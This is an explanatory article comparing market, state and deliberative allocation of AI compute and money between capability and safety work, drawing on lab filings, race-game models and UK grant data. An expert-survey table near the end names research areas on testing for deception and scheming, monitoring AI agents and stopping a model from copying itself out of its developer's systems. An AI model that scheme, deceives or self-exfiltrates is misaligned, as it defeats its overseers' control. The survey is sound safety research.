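# Deliberative allocation of resources to AI development and risk reduction, compared with state and market allocation

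## What is being divided, and three ways to divide it

In deliberative allocation of AI resources, several parties exchange reasons before they settle how to divide money, computing power and research effort. The parties may be a donor's advisers, the members of a joint fund, the residents of a city, or the members of a citizens' assembly, whom organisers choose by lot to reflect the population. Two better-known methods are market allocation, in which competing companies divide the resources by each pursuing its own profit, and state allocation, in which a government divides them by spending or by law. Interest in the choice between these methods grew in 2026 with proposals for pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast companies develop the most capable AI models. Several of those proposals amount to moving resources from one use to another, but leave open who should move them.

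### Three resources and three uses

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They train, study and run those models on computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models that answer questions or write code for people who pay. Capability research makes models able to do more, for example by training a stronger one or testing a better method. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Gan notes that in one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. All three uses need the same chips, so an hour of chip time spent on safety neither serves a customer nor advances the next model. Anthropic, a frontier lab, describes its compute as "a single, fungible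 pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. This slightly overstates how interchangeable the compute is, since Anthropic also warns there that it could end up with leased or dedicated hardware poorly suited to its needs.

Money is more flexible, because it buys both chips and people, though with a delay. Researchers' time is the hardest resource to reassign. Someone who has spent years making training cheaper can't become an expert on deceptive behaviour in models within a week. Policy proposals still treat researchers' time alongside compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to shift "compute and talent" towards serving users and building applications, or towards making further automation safer. The distinction between compute and researchers' time is also becoming less clear, as AI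 does more of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The lines between the uses are also blurry, so people who want to write rules about them have had to decide which way to err. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their mock-up of a company's compute disclosure includes categories missing from the three-way scheme, such as idle chips (7 percent)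 and programs that watch for misuse (4 percent).

### Market, state and deliberative allocation

Market allocation is the division that results when companies, investors and customers each make their own decisions in response to prices and profit. SpaceX, for instance, trains its Grok models in its own large data centres and rents out some of the capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). By November Elon Musk was warning that renting out the chips might earn more than using them to develop new AI capabilities (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Anthropic presumably offered more than SpaceX expected to make from using the chips itself, and nobody had to rule that Anthropic's models deserved them more than Grok did.

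Under state allocation, a government decides the division through its spending or binding rules. One option proposed in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models. This would be a nearly pure case of state allocation, because the amount a company was willing to pay for another training run would no longer affect the division.

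In deliberative allocation, several parties exchange reasons and then decide how to divide resources, or advise on the division. For example, a panel of advisers might read the same grant applications from safety researchers, debate them and decide how much of a donor's money each applicant gets. The closest international example is probably the Singapore Consensus, a series that began in 2025 with a statement of priorities for AI safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists many participants, including people from Meta, ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Korea AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme. This is the weakest form of deliberative allocation because a list of priorities is only advice and doesn't itself distribute money.

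Real institutions mix these modes of allocation. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the dispute over economic planning was about who should plan, not whether anyone should. A frontier lab competes in a market, but its managers allocate chips internally by instruction and argument. A government can let a deliberative panel allocate its grant money. The money in a deliberative joint fund may come from a fortune made selling software.

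### The value of the last unit

A division of resources is more efficient the closer it comes to producing the greatest total benefit those resources could produce. To reach that maximum, the last unit of a resource should be worth the same in every use, a rule Hayek treated as already settled in his opening paragraph. Economists call the extra benefit from one more unit its marginal value. If a chip would add more benefit in safety research than it now adds in capability research, moving it raises the total, and further moves keep raising the total until the marginal values are equal.

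Suppose a lab has 9 units of compute, and gives x of them to capability research and y to safety research. (Customers are left out to keep the sum small.) Let the marginal value be 12 − x in capability research and 12 − 2y in safety research. Both start at 12, but the value of safety work falls twice as fast, perhaps because fewer good experiments are ready to run. Setting the two equal gives

12 − x = 12 − 2y, so x = 2y.

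Since x + y = 9, the answer is x = 6 and y = 3, and the last unit is worth 6 in either use. The total value of this split is 81, compared with about 77.6 for an even split and 67.5 for putting everything into capability research.

The even split loses, so a percentage alone doesn't show whether an allocation is good. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in that July week. Whether that was too low depends on what another unit of safety research would have achieved compared with another unit of anything else. In Gan's model, what is given up for extra safety compute also depends on where the compute comes from. Taking it from customers reduces their services now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when research chips become available to serve customers.

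### Externalities, public goods and free riding

The calculation above rests on the unstated assumption that both marginal values include everyone's gains and losses, but a company mostly counts its own. Effects of a transaction on people who are not party to it are called externalities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the standard example of a factory whose pollution reaches people who never bought its product. Suppose each unit of capability research also imposes a risk on outsiders, valued at 3. Its marginal value to everyone is then 9 − x, and the efficient split moves to x = 5 and y = 4. A lab that counts only its own gains and losses stays at x = 6 and y = 3, even if it is neither reckless nor ill-meaning.

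Safety research has the opposite problem, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't be prevented from using if they don't pay. A published method for detecting deception in a model is a good example, because ten labs can use it as easily as one. A March 2025 report listed among the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's publications examines AI safety as a global public good. But not all safety work is a public good. A lab can keep a finding secret, and a more reliable model attracts customers, so some of this work pays for itself.

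Suppose a unit of safety research costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of three labs. It is worth 1.5 to them together, which is more than it costs, but a lab that bought it alone would pay 1 and get only 0.5 back, so none of them does. If all three split the cost equally, each comes out about 0.17 ahead. Each lab would do better still by free riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. If the other two split the cost, they would break even and the free rider would gain 0.5.

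The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is the right amount. Buyers of an ordinary good each compare their own marginal benefit with the price. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so their benefits have to be added together before the comparison:

MB₁ + MB₂ + MB₃ = MC,

where MB is each party's marginal benefit and MC the marginal cost. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, finds the same idea earlier in Howard Bowen and Erik Lindahl. In the example the sum for the first unit is 1.5 against a cost of 1. The labs should therefore buy it, and go on buying until a further unit is worth only a third to each of them.

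Somebody has to find out what those benefits are, and the parties have a reason to lie about them. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's argument that self-interest leads people to give "false signals" and pretend to care less about a shared good than they do. This is usually an argument against leaving public goods to the market, but it applies equally to a government that bills each lab according to its stated benefit, or to a committee that asks everyone what they would contribute.

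People can also free ride by refusing to hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes contributing resources from exercising restraint, such as limiting pollution. Paying for safety research is a contribution, while pacing is a form of restraint. A lab that speeds ahead while its rivals slow down enjoys the lower risk without the lost sales. The same entry quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the rest. There are few frontier labs, so in number they look more like the two neighbours, which is some reason to think talking could work.

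Who takes part in the deliberation also matters. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, Arrow (1969) argued that when markets fail, the collective action that repairs them need not come from a government. But he also recalled Adam Smith's remark that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting to raise prices. He thought this happens because producers can bargain more easily with each other than with their customers. A meeting of labs alone might produce a fund for safety research or, just as easily, an agreement to compete less and charge more.

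### The knowledge problem

Even if everybody were honest and public-spirited, an allocator would still need to know the two curves in the worked example. Hayek objected to central planning on the grounds that no single mind ever has such facts. They are scattered among many people, they change from day to day, and some are tacit, meaning that people act on them but can't write them down for a central office. In a lab, this might be an engineer's sense that an experiment has stalled, or the fact that a cluster will be idle tonight. Hayek thought that the person on the spot should make such decisions, and that prices supply the rest of what that person needs to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without learning why. Prices for rented chips work the same way. However, a lower chance of catastrophe has no market price, so Hayek's remedy stops working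 roughly where the public good begins. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. His concession supports using panels to judge the merits of a research agenda more than it supports using them to decide what to run on a cluster that is idle tonight.

### Efficiency and fairness

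Most people might still reject an efficient division. Arrow noted that even where markets work perfectly, the price system settles incomes only by preserving the status quo, and that changing them takes some collective mechanism. So each way of dividing AI resources also has to be judged on procedural fairness, which concerns who has a say in the division, and distributive fairness, which concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens and risks. A division can be fair in one way but not the other. A donor may fund work that protects the poorest people without asking any of them, and a properly run vote may put the risk on the minority that lost.

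Nor can a government simply settle efficiency first and fairness later. The economist Richard Musgrave proposed something like that separation, but Bergstrom gives an example in which it fails. Two people share a fixed stock of wealth, and one cares more about the public good than the other. The efficient amount of the public good depends on how private income is divided between them. It is three fifths of total wealth if their private incomes are equal, and it rises from a half towards two thirds as private income shifts to the person who cares more. By analogy, the efficient amount of safety research may depend on how wealth is divided between people who expect to gain from AI and people who mostly fear it.

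The two tests lead to five questions about each case: who decides, on what information, how quickly, who pays, and who bears the risk. The first is the simplest. The second is often harder to answer because outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab; Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. Speed matters because compute may not stay available. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, so an assembly that takes a year to convene could be dividing compute that has already gone elsewhere. The money may come from a lab's customers, its shareholders, a donor or the taxpayer, but the risk can also fall on others, since a serious failure of AI safety could harm people who never used the product.

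## Market allocation: how competing AI companies split money and compute

A few companies decide how to divide most of the money and compute that goes into frontier AI. Outsiders mostly had to guess how they did it until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts in an S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. From those accounts, some leaked figures and a handful of estimates, we now know total spending fairly well and how labs divide it roughly, but very little about how much goes to safety.

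### What the companies invest

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Sales have kept up so far, with Anthropic taking in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

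OpenAI's sales covered much less of its costs, with revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, takes these numbers from an audited statement that Ed Zitron reported on and the Financial Times verified, not from a public filing. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but that total doesn't show how much would go to research and how much to serving customers.

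Anthropic's future compute commitments are far larger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draw on the same filing, but the second puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because the two articles count different things. Even $567 billion equals about 14 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is betting heavily on growth.

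### How labs divide their compute

Gan collects several estimates of the split, most of them from Epoch AI, and adds bounds from Anthropic's filing.

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development |
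| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The 73 percent covers more than research and development. It also includes use of Anthropic's models by free users and by Anthropic itself, so the research and development share could be well below it. Gan also points out that these shares are measured in dollars and include some safety work.

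If at most 27 percent of the $8.945 billion went to paying customers, then at most about $2.4 billion of compute brought in $16.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic also says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so a company interested only in this quarter's sales would presumably move chips from research to customers. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, in which Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

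The largest gap in the data is the share of resources that goes to safety. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research compute rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing, as quoted by Gan. Anthropic also cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor measure of total safety effort. For example, a team that reads a model's outputs may cost a lot in salaries but use few chips. These figures don't include Anthropic's spending on such staff, and no comparable safety breakdown from OpenAI or Google seems to be public. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people, but this is hard to check without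 accounts that report safety separately.

### The case for leaving the split to companies

Customers who pay $16 billion in six months give better evidence of what they want than a survey would, because they could have spent the money on something else. An allocator without prices would have to ask hospitals, banks and programmers how much they valued the next million answers from a model, and all of them would have reason to exaggerate.

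Competition also lets several companies try different plans at once. Anthropic concentrated early on selling to businesses, and Axios credits that choice for much of the company's lead in mid-2026. OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters to about half in a year, while Anthropic's was somewhere in between. Nobody knew in advance which split was best, and a single allocator would have had to choose one. When a company chooses badly, its investors bear the loss. OpenAI's investors had volunteered to take the risk of its $20.92 billion operating loss in 2025, whereas taxpayers would have borne the loss from a failed public programme of the same size.

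The case for market allocation draws on a general result in economics that, under certain conditions, a competitive market divides resources so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, warns that concentration in the AI market might violate those conditions. Externalities also violate them, because investors can absorb the losses from a bankruptcy but not the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

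Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can leave too few companies experimenting, because companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments for free. When being first brings a large advantage, they find that companies instead release products too early. Early release becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

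### A race between two labs

A simple game shows how sensible companies can end up with less safety than they would like. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose to be either careful or fast. A careful lab spends enough on safety and releases its models later. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
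| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between going fast and being careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they'd get if both were careful. Better information wouldn't help, because neither lab is making a mistake.

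Repetition might help. Suppose the labs play every year, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast for good. A lab that breaks ranks gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If d is the weight it puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, staying careful pays when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

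A lab that expects the race to end within a year has a d close to zero, so it will go fast. The arrangement also fails if neither lab can see what the other is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose a development speed between a full pause and a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one kind of equilibrium, firms with equal technology pause if they are only slightly above the threshold, without any government telling them to, but race if they are too far above it. Faster safety progress doesn't reliably prevent racing. When the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even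 if safety advances almost as fast as technology can. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two further results, that a high enough disaster risk rules out perpetual racing and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

People in experiments behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind helped explain the unsafe choices, along with a taste for risk. This is weak evidence about labs, because a company's board has more time and advisers than a participant in an experiment. Anthropic's own statements are more direct evidence. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it won't pace development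 alone, and Anthropic expected its published measurements, which include the compute split, to shift if labs coordinated on pacing.

### More labs, cheaper chips

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, include two factors that the two-lab game leaves out, the number of competing labs and how much compute they can afford. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

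They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, but they make it more dangerous above that level. A credible promise by one firm to go slower can lead the others to slow down too.

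Compute prices are the subject of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' performance added together, and a disaster costs everyone. The odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, s, are

s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ,

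and performance is B × (performance compute)^β. A and B are constants, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as models get more capable.

If cheaper chips let each lab double both kinds of compute, each lab's odds of causing no disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). For example, if two labs each have odds of 9 to 1, each has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, and the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the compute raises that joint chance to about 84 percent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, the joint chance falls to about 78 percent, even though each lab uses twice as much compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. No one has a good measurement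 of θ for frontier models, so it is not known whether falling chip prices are good or bad for safety.

A small discount for only one lab can make the outcome less safe by intensifying the race, but a very large one makes it almost perfectly safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can afford to spend on safety. Favouring the lab that worries most about safety doesn't reliably help, since subsidizing a lab that is only somewhat more worried than its rivals often lowers safety.

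Both models therefore imply that fewer, richer labs would be better. This is a problem for the market's defenders, because removing rivals weakens the race but also removes the parallel experiments and price pressure that made the market attractive. Labs that merged into a monopoly would also still have a reason to hurry, since they would still prefer profit sooner rather than later. Gan's race paper treats this preference, called discounting, separately from the contest between labs.

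### What lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the value US agencies use when assessing safety rules, about $10 million per life. That figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

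Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects decades of remaining life, and people can spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. Jones rounds this to 5 percent and puts no value on future generations in this calculation. He compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

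Willingness to pay is only an upper limit, however, because the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones accounts for this in a model whose baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million runs with varied assumptions, the average optimum is 8.1 percent. The optimum is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it.

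Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost almost 1.6 years' GDP, but removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. With the full cost counted, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

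The case for spending 1 to 5 percent of GDP could still hold, but it depends on how large the risk is and whether money can reduce it, and economists can't settle either question from their own data. In Jones's baseline, a 1 percentage point cut in risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade breaks even if it lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.92 percent, and spending 5 percent a year breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 0.58 percent. A higher starting risk makes either level of spending easier to justify. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. At 5 percent, with everything else in the baseline unchanged, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety.

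### How much companies actually spend on safety

There seems to be no published estimate of total current spending on AI safety, but compute figures give a sense of scale. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If 6 percent of that went to safety, it would come to $2.4 billion a year. This is an overestimate if the July week was typical, because the 6 percent applied only to research compute. If five labs each spent as much, the total would be $12 billion, or about 0.04 percent of US GDP. Salaries, universities, governments and donors would add to this, but 1 percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, about seven times Anthropic's whole compute bill. The field could hardly spend that much well next year, because it would run out of trained people and worthwhile experiments long before it ran out of money. Jones's calculation is a better argument for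 expanding safety work until an extra dollar is no longer worth spending than for any particular percentage.

By the same numbers, a company would stop much earlier. For the shareholders of a lab worth $1 trillion, roughly the valuation at which Axios thought Anthropic might go public, removing a 1 percent chance of losing the whole company is worth $10 billion. If each person in the US values removing a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000, removing that risk is worth about $34 trillion to the US population. The shareholders also value reducing their own risk of death, but there are few of them.

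### Liability, insurance and customers who want reliability

Defenders of the market can answer that other dangerous industries don't race like this. Drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely cut corners on safety, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to regulatory approval, liability, insurance, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. In the two-lab game, an expected legal bill of slightly more than 1 for going fast would reduce the payoffs for doing so to below 3 and below 1, and each lab would choose to be careful whatever the other did.

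Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage. The company would go bankrupt long before paying it all, so an accident ten times worse would cost its owners nothing more, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Insurers could inspect labs and charge careless ones more, but their capital is also limited, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

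Customers can put considerable pressure on AI companies over failures they notice. A bank won't keep paying for a model that invents figures, and Jensen and colleagues observe that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that isn't both capable and safe. In such markets, θ is low or even negative, and the conflict between safety and performance largely disappears. Concern for reputation also encourages safety. As Gan notes, Anthropic says in its filing that it has held back some models, or offered them to fewer users at first, so its safeguards could catch up. That is a real sacrifice, although Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. These pressures are much weaker when the harm is rare or falls on someone other than the buyer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is, so they may choose on features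 and performance instead.

A government could strengthen companies' incentives to invest in safety and still leave the decisions to them. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure products. These would make safety research more profitable without making capability research unprofitable. However, tax officials would have to decide which research counted as safety research.

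### Who decides and who bears the risk

Market allocation is fast. Anthropic's quarterly compute expense rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, and a public body would probably have taken too long to approve such an increase. The market is also a good way to find out what paying customers want. Its main weakness on efficiency is in providing safety that protects people other than the buyer and the company, which could be a very large part of safety.

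Market allocation does worse on fairness. Customers influence the split in proportion to what they spend, and investors at most in proportion to what they own. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special share even after the public buys stock. People who neither use the product nor own the stock have no say in how much goes to safety. They may well gain from better medicines or cheaper services, but they also bear part of the risk, and unlike OpenAI's investors they never agreed to it.

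## State allocation: public AI programmes and safety grants

A government can make everyone pay for safety research through taxes, and an elected one also gives some say to people who never buy an AI product or own a share in a lab. Both would help where the market is weakest. But so far, governments have put far more money into developing and using AI than into making it safe. Spending is their main tool today, though they can also direct how private compute is used, for example by requiring labs to use a minimum share of it for safety research.

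### What governments spend on AI

The US government spent about $4.2 billion on AI research and development in 2025, and the president requested $2.8 billion for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The council says the drop is partly because agencies tend to spend more than they request in priority fields. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $2.8 billion on compute in less than a month.

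Some of the plans for 2027 are larger. Government Executive (2026) reported $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy, some of it for seven AI supercomputers. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure programme, which received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog. The White House promised $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American. That money would come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, in a year when total federal research funding was set to fall. These sums may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice.

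The closest thing the US has to an AI safety budget is the funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests frontier models. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to the House members who draft spending bills. The administration wanted to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for 2027. Part of the increase would go to promoting frontier AI that protects "free speech and American values" rather than to safety, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Other agencies also fund some safety research, but federal figures don't separate it from other AI work, so total safety spending is higher than CAISI's budget by an unknown amount.

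Public figures for other governments are patchier.

| Government | Development and use of AI | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.8 billion requested for research and development, 2026 | $10 million for CAISI, 2026 |
| China | $184 billion put into AI companies by government funds, 2000–2023 | No clear public figure |
| European Union | €20 billion target for very large AI data centres, announced in 2025 | About €9 million for outside technical help on AI safety, 2025 |
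| United Kingdom | Up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, announced in 2025 | £100 million to start what became the AI Security Institute, 2023 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The Chinese total covers 24 years and uses a broad definition of an AI company, though a newer national AI fund started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The European target includes private money, and scientists in many fields will use the Edinburgh machine. The safety column leaves out the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. Even with generous allowances for these differences, only Britain's safety figure exceeds 1 percent of the figure beside it. A small share would be fine if extra safety money achieved very little, so officials need a way to judge what it would achieve.

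### How the UK chose 20 safety projects

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and funds research. Its Systemic Safety Grants pay for work on protecting hospitals, banks, transport and other systems people depend on as AI spreads through them. The programme drew more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits in Britain and abroad, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the evaluation. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. An expert panel under Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed these on merit and potential impact. The institute itself chose the final 20 projects and gave each up to £200,000.

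The state therefore made the decision, on the experts' advice. The panel may well have debated the proposals at length, but the institute's announcement includes neither the panel's scores nor the reasons for rejecting the other 62. A rejected applicant can't tell from it whether the panel doubted the science or the institute wanted a different mix of topics.

The winning projects include a study of AI in high-hazard industries by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and one by a University of Nottingham researcher on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, and overseas institutions participate only as partners.

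The 20 grants total at most £4 million, so the selection process seems to have taken a lot of work for the money awarded. If each application took ten days to write, the 280 or more unsuccessful teams spent about 2,800 working days on theirs, or nearly 13 years of one person's time, not counting the reviewers' time. Larger grants would fund more research for the same amount of application work. The institute has since put more money into alignment research through the Alignment Project, a joint fund with companies and foundations.

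### How officials learn what to fund

Reviewers can rank only the proposals they receive, so officials need a view of the whole of safety research to decide which fields to invite proposals in. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide this view in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

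Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a score out of 25. The tractability rating is close to respondents' estimate of the marginal value of money in each area.

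| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

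The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. The general pattern is more reliable, with practical testing and monitoring near the top and machine learning theory near the bottom.

Several areas rated as important looked too hard to make progress on with $10 million. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think governments are especially well placed to fund such work because they can commit large sums for years.

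The respondents were rating their own fields, though, so they had the motive Samuelson worried about, to give whatever answers would bring in money. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Of the 43 who described their backgrounds, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government. Ratings also can't capture the local and tacit knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked, and they go out of date quickly. When the results came out in May 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had already raised new safety questions.

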